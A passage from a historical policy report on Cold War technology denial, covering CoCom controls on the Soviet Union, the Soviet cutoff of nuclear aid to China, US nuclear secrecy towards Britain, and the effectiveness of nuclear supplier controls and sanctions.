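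Copying does not always keep a country behind. Japanese companies also built IBM-compatible computers in the 1970s and became serious competitors to IBM. They had demanding customers, good suppliers and a reason to improve on the original. Soviet managers had production quotas, which they risked missing if they stopped a line to install something new. Secrecy also kept engineers from learning about one another's work, and design institutes sometimes designed computers that factories could not build without a redesign.

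Hanson found similar passivity in the chemical industry. The managers of one plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns.

Soviet organisations also competed for the technology that did arrive. Galeev and Sastry describe archival records in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries often asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. The embargo made such computers scarcer, but nobody in Moscow ensured they went where they would be most useful.

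The Soviet Union's poor absorption of Western technology seems to conflict with the CIA's finding that Western equipment had saved Soviet chipmakers about ten years. Both were probably true because the Soviet military had first claim on engineers, money and materials, and could make imported machines work in a few favoured plants. Spreading the technology through the rest of the economy was much harder. The CIA's 1985 paper concluded that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, and that other users would face the shortages. Withholding a machine therefore probably hurt military chip plants more than most civilian industry.

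### The case that the lag reduced danger

One argument is that the lag preserved a stable military balance in Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* describes a 1988 discussion in which General Robert Marsh, a former head of Air Force Systems Command, explained that the United States relied on better technology to offset larger Soviet forces. If the Soviet Union had matched Western electronics as well, NATO would have needed much larger armies or would have had to depend even more on threatening to use nuclear weapons first, which was cheaper but more likely to turn a crisis into a nuclear war.

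*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), by the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, makes a more ambitious argument, linking technological isolation to the end of the Cold War. Western companies were increasingly spreading research and production across several countries, which let them share costs and use the best suppliers. The Soviet bloc was outside these networks, and the Soviet Union could not expect to join them while the rivalry continued. The bloc had to develop almost everything itself, which became more expensive as technology grew more complex. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these costs, along with slow growth and a heavy military burden, pushed Soviet leaders towards retrenchment.

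The CIA's estimates fit parts of this account. Defence took 14 to 16 percent of Soviet output from 1960 to 1990, in an economy little more than half the size of the American one, and weapons procurement stopped growing after 1975. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, he treated the technology gap as urgent. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reports that he chose microelectronics, computers, telecommunications and automated machine tools to lead the economy's revival. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* reports that his government also used the defence sector to help with civilian production, from tractors to industrial robots, and moved some of the sector's best managers to civilian jobs.

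But defence spending accelerated for three years after Gorbachev took office, including a burst on aircraft and missiles. The Soviet goal was still to equal the West's technical, economic and military strength by 2000, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*. Procurement fell sharply only later, as Gorbachev's programme to modernise industry was failing.

Experts did not foresee the Soviet Union's retrenchment abroad. In 1984 the CIA thought economic trouble was unlikely to bring leaders with significantly different foreign policy aims to power by 1990. Robert English's 2002 reply to Brooks and Wohlforth gave more weight than they did to the new ideas of Soviet reformers. The economic pressure was real, but other leaders might have responded by cutting consumers' living standards further instead of retrenching.

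### The case that it did not

The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear weapons. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from a few hundred warheads in the mid-1950s to more than 40,000 in 1986. CNN Money (1985) reported that most Western analysts considered Soviet strategic weapons essentially as powerful and accurate as American ones, despite the lag in electronics. Soviet designers tended to avoid complicated weapons that depended on advanced computers, which a missile did not need in order to destroy a city.

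The embargo mostly delayed capabilities that added little to the risk of catastrophe. According to the CIA's 1985 paper, however, the lag did hamper Soviet work on missile defence and on large systems for commanding forces in real time. It is unclear whether this reduced danger. A weaker missile defence left the American deterrent intact, but slow or unreliable command systems are dangerous for everyone during a crisis.

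The lag also frightened Soviet leaders. Their rules required designers to compare every major project with the best Western technology before it could go ahead, so American advances created pressure for Soviet ones. Western analysts cited by CNN Money expected Moscow to respond to the American push in microelectronics at almost any economic cost.

Some Soviet officials feared that falling further behind the United States would make war more likely. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power. It was supposed to warn the leadership if the Soviet Union became weak enough to tempt the United States to strike first.

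### How much credit or blame the controls deserve

The controls probably deserve some credit for preserving the Western military lead. They plausibly delayed Soviet military electronics by a few years, and poor absorption of foreign technology and Soviet management probably explain most of the remaining lag. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", which is defensible if the aim was only to preserve the military lead. The benefit was mainly to the balance of conventional forces.

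The controls did much less to cause Soviet retrenchment. The CIA repeatedly found that imports of Western technology were too small, relative to total Soviet investment, to substantially affect the overall economy. If so, blocking some of those imports cannot have contributed much to the slowdown. Gorbachev's economy also suffered from falling energy prices after 1985, the Chernobyl disaster, bad weather for farming and his own badly designed reforms.

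Soviet isolation also had deeper causes than CoCom. For most of the Cold War the Soviet government did not let foreign companies own factories, its currency was not convertible, and few of its manufactured goods could compete in Western markets. Levin and colleagues note that about 85 percent of Soviet trade with the United States was in agricultural goods that needed no export licence. If Soviet leaders had opened their economy in the 1970s, CoCom would have kept it out of the most advanced production networks. Since they did not, the controls mostly blocked economic ties that the Soviet system already prevented.

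The embargo also deserves only limited blame for Soviet fears. American missiles in Europe and President Reagan's plan for a missile defence gave Soviet leaders more direct reasons for alarm than the rules on exporting computers did. The embargo reinforced their belief that the West wanted to keep their country weak, but they would have feared American technology even without it.

The controls may have had another drawback, which is even harder to estimate. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, American diplomats sometimes wanted to relax them in exchange for Soviet agreement to arms control. If such an offer had secured even a modest extra limit on nuclear missiles, it would have reduced the danger that the embargo left almost unchanged.

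## Cutting off a partner: Soviet nuclear aid to China and American secrecy towards Britain

CoCom withheld technology from an adversary that had little reason to expect anything else, but the Soviet Union and the United States also cut off partners. In 1959 and 1960, Moscow ended its help to China's nuclear weapons program. In 1946, the US Congress had shut Britain out of the atomic project that British scientists had worked on during the war. Britain tested its own bomb about six years after Congress acted, and China tested one a little over five years after the first Soviet refusal. China and the Soviet Union later came close to war, while Britain and the United States became closer nuclear allies than they had been before.

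### Why Khrushchev helped

Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but he wanted one, and American nuclear threats during the 1954–55 crisis over Taiwan gave him more reason to seek it. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was surprised. He answered that Soviet weapons already protected China and that Mao would do better to spend the money on the economy, and he offered a small research reactor instead. In January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a weapons program anyway, and Mao told the meeting that China could succeed even without Soviet help.

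*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, argues that Khrushchev gave China nuclear aid in return for political support. In 1954 he was still competing to succeed Stalin. Soviet officials later put off Chinese requests for help with bombs and missiles, but in June 1957 Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him and Mao backed him. Within weeks, the officials agreed to negotiate.

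Soviet nuclear officials had their own reasons for aiding China. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, describes an April 1954 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and his minister proposed giving China a reactor, a particle accelerator and several tons of uranium. They made the proposal six months before Mao's request, in response to American nuclear aid in Western Europe. A second letter mentioned the uranium deposits in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

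John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) also gives uranium an important role, arguing that Moscow promised full-scale help in the winter of 1955–56 to get Chinese ore. Shen and Xia reject this, because a revised agreement in 1956 left China in charge of its own mines. Uranium may help explain the early civilian aid, but the timing of the weapons aid fits Khrushchev's political troubles better.

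### What China received

In an agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model and blueprints of an atomic bomb, sample missiles, help with a test site, and equipment for enriching uranium. A bomb needs a high concentration of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. The plant that China built at Lanzhou raised the concentration by pumping uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes. Uranium-235, the lighter isotope, gets through only slightly more easily, so the plant had to repeat the step thousands of times.

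Much of the promised help arrived. The research reactor near Beijing started up in June 1958. Sixty railway cars brought R-2 missiles and their equipment. The Soviet army had retired them, but Chinese crews could learn from them. A Soviet team under Evgeny Vorobyev helped China's main nuclear institute grow from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 specialists in two and a half years. Soviet and Chinese sources disagree about how many Soviet specialists worked on the program, giving figures from 640 to more than 1,000.

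Moscow also limited what it shared. In the summer of 1958 three Soviet weapons designers lectured in China on how a bomb works, but each could discuss only his own part of a 1951 design. A Soviet commander told a missile instructor not to answer Chinese questions about anything Moscow had not yet delivered. The Chinese scholars Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, quoted by Shen and Xia, found that the Soviet Union shared advanced reactor technology but withheld the technology for the enrichment plant and its barriers. China therefore had enrichment machines it could not yet reproduce. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese program, concluded that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated weapons and stay well behind.

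### From the Taiwan Strait to the recall

In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, an island near its coast that the American-backed government on Taiwan held. Beijing had not consulted Moscow, yet the Soviet Union felt obliged to declare publicly that its nuclear weapons protected China. Khrushchev now had reason to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States.

China and the Soviet Union also had a smaller quarrel over an American missile. During the fighting, a Sidewinder fired by a Taiwanese aircraft landed in China without exploding, and Soviet advisers asked to examine it. The Chinese put them off for months, then handed it over without the sensor that guided it to its target. Shen and Xia think the dispute helped persuade Khrushchev to withhold the bomb model.

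At first his officials stalled. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model, then complained about its security. According to a Russian account, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter to Beijing suspending delivery. The Soviets explained that they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and that the West might break off the talks if it learned of the transfer. They proposed deciding what to do after about two years, since China would need at least that long to produce material for a bomb. Moscow did want a test ban, though the talks also gave it a convenient excuse to suspend delivery.

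Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev meant the suspension as a warning rather than a complete break. Four months before the suspension, his government had agreed to sell China naval vessels and missiles, and in September 1959 it sent more specialists in military technology. But after the two leaderships quarrelled that October, Moscow slowed or refused most of China's requests for nuclear help. In the summer of 1960 it recalled its nuclear specialists, and all of them had left by 23 August. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

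### Did the withdrawal delay the bomb?

The Soviet Union had promised to help China with 30 nuclear industrial projects, but by September 1960 only nine were complete. Nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. These unfinished factories are the best evidence that the Soviet withdrawal slowed China's work on an atomic bomb, which it first tested on 16 October 1964.

China gave uranium priority over plutonium, the other possible bomb material, because its uranium plant was closer to completion when Soviet help ended. According to an official Chinese history that Ichikawa cites, the main part of the uranium plant at Lanzhou was basically complete by then, but workers had only just poured the foundation of the reactor that was to make plutonium.

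According to the June 1959 letter, Soviet experts thought that China could have bomb material in mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of American policy towards the Chinese program. If the Soviet estimate was right, the withdrawal delayed China by at most about two and a half years. The real delay was probably shorter, because the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward also disrupted the work.

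The Soviet refusal to supply a model bomb may have delayed China only slightly. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reports that Chinese physicists submitted a preliminary design for the first bomb in March 1963, ten months before the uranium was ready. The Soviet Union probably delayed China more by recalling the engineers who were installing equipment at Lanzhou.

Chinese leaders portrayed the cut-off as helpful. They code-named the first bomb 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959. Nie wrote in July 1960 that the pressure might become "the impetus for developing our science and technology". Mao said that Soviet help would have been a difficult debt to repay. In July 1961 the party transferred senior scientists, factory directors, an experienced mining team and a sanatorium to the nuclear ministry. Premier Zhou Enlai had told the ministry to cut lesser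 projects and aim for a bomb within eight years, and it took just over five.

But the bomb was a priority long before the cut-off. In April 1956 the party ordered the transfer of almost 7,000 officials, technicians and workers to nuclear work. Nie told colleagues that October that China would build missiles with or without Soviet aid, and the Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012) dates a decision to seek nuclear self-sufficiency to May 1958. The withdrawal left an existing program to continue without Soviet help, and probably made it more urgent.

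Liu and Liu found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet specialists left. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* cites this finding and concludes that the program never depended on Soviet aid. The finding does not establish that, because China could already have absorbed the aid it most needed. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without its six nuclear agreements with Moscow.

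Both governments had reasons to distort the record. China's official history stresses self-reliance, while Soviet scientists and officials claimed to have saved China at least 15 years. Soviet statements also changed with the audience. In October 1963, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told President Kennedy that the Soviet Union "did not give anything to the Chinese". A year later, shortly before China's first nuclear test, Khrushchev told a visiting Japanese politician that the Soviet Union had supplied the equipment and shown China how to build a bomb.

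Soviet aid probably brought China's bomb forward by several years, and the withdrawal of that aid probably delayed it by one or two. China still got the bomb sooner than it would have without Moscow's help, and had less reason to listen to Moscow.

The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of what China could do alone. A separate group of physicists began work on it in December 1960, after the Soviet specialists had left. Soviet experts had helped design a production line for one of its fuels, but Soviet information about the bomb's design was of little use. According to Zhang, a later team spent about a year on a Soviet "layer-cake" design, which alternates layers of bomb material and fusion fuel, before concluding that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. Researchers also borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library, but found only a sentence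 crediting the American bomb to a "brilliant idea" of the physicist Edward Teller. They worked out the principle themselves, and China tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only two years and eight months after its first atomic test.

### Moscow's lost influence

While China was receiving Soviet aid, it supported Soviet disarmament policy. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, Beijing endorsed a Soviet proposal in December 1957 to halt nuclear tests for two or three years. By October 1960, its foreign ministry was telling Chinese embassies that China could not agree to Khrushchev's plan for complete disarmament.

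Moscow seems to have lacked this support even before the cut-off. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, recalled that Beijing did not answer a Soviet request in 1958 to back a ban on testing and production. When asked in 1959 about the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese replied curtly that they expected the Soviet Union to deliver what it had promised.

China also had a reason unrelated to Soviet aid to oppose the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. Zhou complained that the existing nuclear powers could still test underground, build more bombs and stockpile them. France, which had never relied on Soviet help, also refused to sign.

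After the cut-off, Moscow could no longer offer more aid in return for Chinese restraint. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to supply the model a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage. In July 1960 Zhou told Chinese officials to keep existing agreements but not to press for more. He told them to buy essential technical materials from Western countries and acquire by other means whatever they could not buy.

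### American plans for a strike

The delay also left China without a bomb for longer, while the United States was considering how to stop it from building one. President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would threaten the American position in Asia. He told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of a test ban was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban, including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic", especially without Soviet support.

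Kennedy hoped the Sino-Soviet split would make such support possible. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev refused to discuss it and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far into China without being shot down.

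Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best case against attacking China's nuclear facilities. In an October 1963 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would barely change the military balance, because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that a Chinese bomb "need impose no new military restrictions" on American responses to aggression in Asia. In April 1964 he estimated that a strike would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

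The break-even reasoning from the start of this report supports him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese bomb would add half a percentage point a year to the risk of catastrophe. A strike that delayed the bomb by four and a half years would avoid 2.25 percentage points of risk. If the strike had a 3 percent chance of starting a major war, it would do more harm than good.

Johnson also warned that American intelligence might have missed important targets. Analysts had also misjudged known sites. They thought that a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor, which it did not, and that Lanzhou was far from finished, although it was already producing uranium for the bomb. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the uranium at Lanzhou untouched.

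On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation not to attack China's nuclear facilities without provocation. The administration still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. A month later China tested its bomb and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Burr and Richelson note that China did not attack its neighbours afterwards, as Kennedy had feared it might. The test alarmed India and Japan, where leaders discussed building nuclear weapons of their own.

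The United States would have feared a Chinese bomb whatever Moscow did. The wider Sino-Soviet split, rather than the end of nuclear aid, encouraged Washington to seek Soviet help against it, and also weakened the Soviet protection that might have deterred an attack on China. Withdrawing the aid added perhaps a year or two to the period in which a strike still seemed able to prevent the first test.

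### The 1969 border crisis

The Soviet Union eventually made the kind of threats that Khrushchev had refused to discuss with Harriman. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in a border river. As fighting continued that August, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and one asked an American diplomat how Washington would react. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant it. Chinese leaders feared an attack enough to leave Beijing in October, even though Zhou had met the Soviet premier in September and the two sides had agreed to negotiate.

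The original aid made these threats more credible. Soviet engineers had helped build the Chinese nuclear complex, so Moscow knew where its main sites were. According to the Nuclear Museum, China had feared an attack ever since the split and built a new, secret weapons design centre, partly underground, at Zitong.

The cut-off explains much less of the crisis. The two governments were fighting over territory, after years of ideological hostility and a military build-up along the border. Khrushchev had made the first Soviet nuclear threat against China in September 1964, a month before the Chinese test, when he answered Mao's comments on the border by mentioning "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Even if he had delivered the bomb model in 1959, the two governments would still have disputed the border and quarrelled over how far to cooperate with the West.

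The withdrawal of Soviet nuclear aid was largely a result of the Sino-Soviet split. It added a lasting grievance and removed a practical reason for the two governments to stay on good terms, but it was probably a minor cause of the danger in 1969. The Soviet Union might have been safer if it had never helped China with nuclear weapons, since China would then probably have had fewer by 1969, or none.

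### Why Britain's bomb did not make it an enemy

During the Second World War, British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full cooperation should continue after the war, but few members of Congress knew about their agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, barred American officials from giving any foreign country information about nuclear weapons.

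British ministers were angry, and in January 1947 a small group of them secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. They wanted protection in case the United States withdrew from Europe, and they did not want to depend on Washington for a weapon they thought a great power should have. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain tested its first bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952.

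Britain took slightly longer than China to build a bomb after its partner cut off help. British scientists knew a great deal about bomb design but had no factories to make the material, while China had a nearly finished enrichment plant but still had to work out a design. Both countries had already learned too much for the cut-off to stop them.

The British program did some harm. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale that made material for bombs caught fire and spread radioactive contamination over parts of England. The Soviet Union also faced another nuclear-armed opponent. But the American refusal to share nuclear technology did not create a risk of war between Britain and the United States.

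The main reason is that Britain and the United States did not expect to fight each other. Both feared the Soviet Union, and American bombers were using British bases from 1948. A British bomb added to the force facing the Soviets. China and the Soviet Union also had a common enemy, but they disagreed about how much risk to take in confronting it. They also shared a long, disputed border, and a Chinese bomb could one day threaten Soviet cities.

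How Washington refused may also have helped. The McMahon Act applied to every foreign country, so British ministers could resent it without reading it as a judgement on their conduct. Khrushchev, by contrast, broke a specific promise to China after a dispute over its behaviour.

Britain also regained American assistance, partly because of its independent program. It tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, which in practice meant Britain. The two countries signed a cooperation agreement that July, and Britain later bought American missiles for its submarines.

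The United States refused to help France with nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, yet there was no danger of war between the two countries. Renewed cooperation therefore cannot be what kept the peace between the United States and Britain. Resuming aid probably had a stronger effect on American influence. Britain helped negotiate the 1963 test ban, which France and China both refused to sign.

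## What nuclear supplier controls achieved across many countries

China and Britain each lost the help of a single partner. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on rules about what to withhold. Researchers have since compared many countries that faced those rules. The comparison is difficult because the controls may have had their largest effect on governments that never started a weapons program.

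### India's test and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It had not joined the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections.

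Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in reviews of a book on American nonproliferation policy, report that the test showed Washington how peaceful exports could lead to weapons, and that the treaty alone was not enough. The problem became urgent because French companies were arranging to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and plutonium technology. France had not joined the treaty either, so the export rules that treaty members were drawing up did not apply to it.

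In 1975 the United States brought France, the Soviet Union and four other suppliers to London for secret talks. These produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines, members should export listed nuclear materials and equipment only if the buyer's government promises not to use them for any nuclear explosive, including a "peaceful" one. The buyer must also protect the items from theft, let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them, and attach the same conditions if it passes them on. Members should show restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium-separation plants to anyone.

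The first guidelines left two large gaps. A country could accept inspections of an imported reactor while building other plants without inspections, and it could buy ordinary industrial equipment that was not on the list. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had used such equipment in a large secret weapons program. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods and agreed to make major nuclear sales only to countries that accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. Scheinman (2021) counts this overhaul among the major nonproliferation successes of the 1990s.

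The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own licences. But members tell one another when they refuse to sell a dual-use item, to keep the buyer from simply taking the order to another country. In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment considered these notices especially useful to governments with small intelligence services.

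Unlike CoCom, the group included the Soviet Union from the start. The political scientist Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, argues that each superpower expected that if it armed its allies with nuclear weapons, the other would do the same. Neither would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over the newly armed states. The supplier rules therefore did little to worsen the most dangerous rivalry of the time, although India and some other countries outside the treaty resented them.

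### Whether foreign help spreads nuclear weapons

Withholding help can slow the spread of nuclear weapons only if help speeds it up. Countries rarely develop weapons programs entirely on their own, according to Carnegie's (2010) summary of a discussion with the researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright.

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig found that countries that received the most sensitive kinds of nuclear help, such as bomb designs and plants for making bomb material, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than countries that did not. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kroenig's work for a count of at least 14 such transfers between 1958 and 2002. That is so few that reclassifying two or three could noticeably change a statistical result.

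Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons program and to complete one, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that civilian training and equipment make a bomb cheaper, and therefore more tempting to a government that feels threatened.

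These results probably overstate how many programs refusing help would prevent, because governments that already want a bomb have more reason to seek it, and suppliers may favour capable countries that would have made progress anyway.

Nicholas Miller reached a different result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared countries with and without nuclear power programs, counting countries still building their first reactors as having programs. Countries with power programs were not significantly more likely to start a weapons program. Among countries with weapons programs, having nuclear power did not make success significantly more likely. Miller thinks the political effects of nuclear power offset the technical help it gives a weapons program. Power reactors bring inspectors and attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, and a country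 that has invested in them loses more if its suppliers impose sanctions.

Both findings could be true, since Fuhrmann counted many kinds of cooperation besides power reactors. If Miller is right, a supplier that refuses to sell a country power reactors loses leverage and a reason to send inspectors, and does little to prevent a bomb. The case for refusing to sell an enrichment plant is much stronger, and the suppliers' guidelines roughly follow this distinction.

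### Kemp's argument that controls came too late

The best-known challenge to supply controls comes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who had advised the US State Department. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) covers the history of the gas centrifuge in twenty countries and draws on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp's research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

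Kemp found that almost any state could make a basic centrifuge of the kind engineers developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had succeeded with very few people and resources. Kemp thinks the technological barrier was once real but disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary industry became able to meet a centrifuge's requirements. If so, the barrier was already weakening when the suppliers agreed on their rules.

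Kemp concludes that governments should concentrate on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as military threats and prestige. He has strong evidence of what a competent team can do, but weaker evidence of what governments that want a bomb will do. Many of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons, while Pakistan, Iran and Libya all relied on foreign centrifuge designs. Kemp also accepts that poor institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

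### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s, was Pakistan's best-known supplier of foreign centrifuge designs. He stole plans from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations, and took them home. Pakistan then bought equipment through a network of foreign companies and middlemen. Khan later used similar contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

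*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes how countries that the main suppliers refused began to supply one another. Pakistan had enrichment technology but was short of foreign currency, and North Korea had missiles to trade. According to officials cited in the paper, North Korea gave Pakistan plans for its Nodong missile starting in 1993, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. That year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge blueprints and components to North Korea. The 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States had frozen North Korea's plutonium production, which gave the country a reason to look for another route to a bomb.

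Braun and Chyba feared that such exchanges would eventually make export controls irrelevant, because developing countries would build their own factories and trade for whatever they lacked. Ellis (2001) had already found in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that the usual controls sometimes slowed this trade or raised its cost but otherwise barely affected it.

Montgomery argues that Khan's help slowed the countries that received it. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue the stolen design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete a design, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems, and some of the parts they bought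 were used or broken.

Khan's customers also became easier to detect because they needed the same parts. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and intercepted the ship carrying it. That December, Libya agreed to give up its weapons program.

The comparison between six years and two probably exaggerates the harm that Khan's designs did. Countries bought foreign plans partly because they doubted they could make the equipment themselves, so without Khan they might have taken much longer than the average, or never succeeded. North Korea chose a better design than Iran and Libya and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this has helped the country build a larger stockpile, though its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. He goes too far in calling the spread of centrifuges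 a nonproliferation success. The network also sold Libya documents describing a bomb, and investigators could not rule out that other customers had copies.

### Mismanagement and delay

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans blames failed weapons programs mostly on the governments that ran them. By his count, all seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average.

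Hymans argues that many of the later projects were in states whose rulers interfered in scientific work and valued loyalty over competence. Iraq's leaders pressed their scientists for quick results and got very little, whereas China's scientists had more freedom to organise the work. Other studies that Montgomery cites find that personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

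The slowdown after 1970 has other possible explanations, since the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect that year and the suppliers agreed on their rules a few years later. Denial and bad management can also reinforce each other, because a badly run laboratory that cannot buy a machine may spend years waiting for smugglers to supply it, when a well-run one might design a substitute.

Lisa Langdon Koch is more favourable to supply controls. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), she argues that they matter even when they fail to block a program, because repeated setbacks can lead a government to slow or abandon it. Her later book, *Nuclear Decisions* (2023), traces nine countries' decisions to speed up or reverse their programs. It covers three periods, 1941–1964, 1965–1974 and the years since 1975, each with stronger international constraints than the one before. Leaders rarely make one final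 decision to build a bomb. They return to the question when money runs short or the threat changes, and a program that is years late gives them more occasions to stop it. The evidence is thinner for secretive governments such as the Soviet one, because few records show what advisers told their leaders.

Argentina and Brazil both had military governments in the 1970s that wanted nuclear plants free from full inspection. Other countries refused to supply technology, which made the plants slower and more expensive to build. Neither country had a bomb when civilians took over, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. But Montgomery thinks neither had a clear reason to go on to build a bomb, so the refusals may have delayed projects that would have stalled anyway.

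### The governments that never started

Studies of weapons programs leave out every government that decided not to start one. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) tries to correct for this by using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, along with case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or plutonium technology without meeting strict conditions. This made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller found that sanctions since then have not stopped programs already under way, but the threat of them has deterred governments from starting. The threat works best on countries that depend on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. Governments that depend very little on the United States start programs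 anyway and then face sanctions.

As a result, sanctions look less effective than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 24. The other six start programs, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. A study of imposed sanctions would report one success in six, although the policy had stopped 25 governments out of 30. The record of supply controls has a similar bias, since a government that knows nobody will sell it an enrichment plant may never ask for one.

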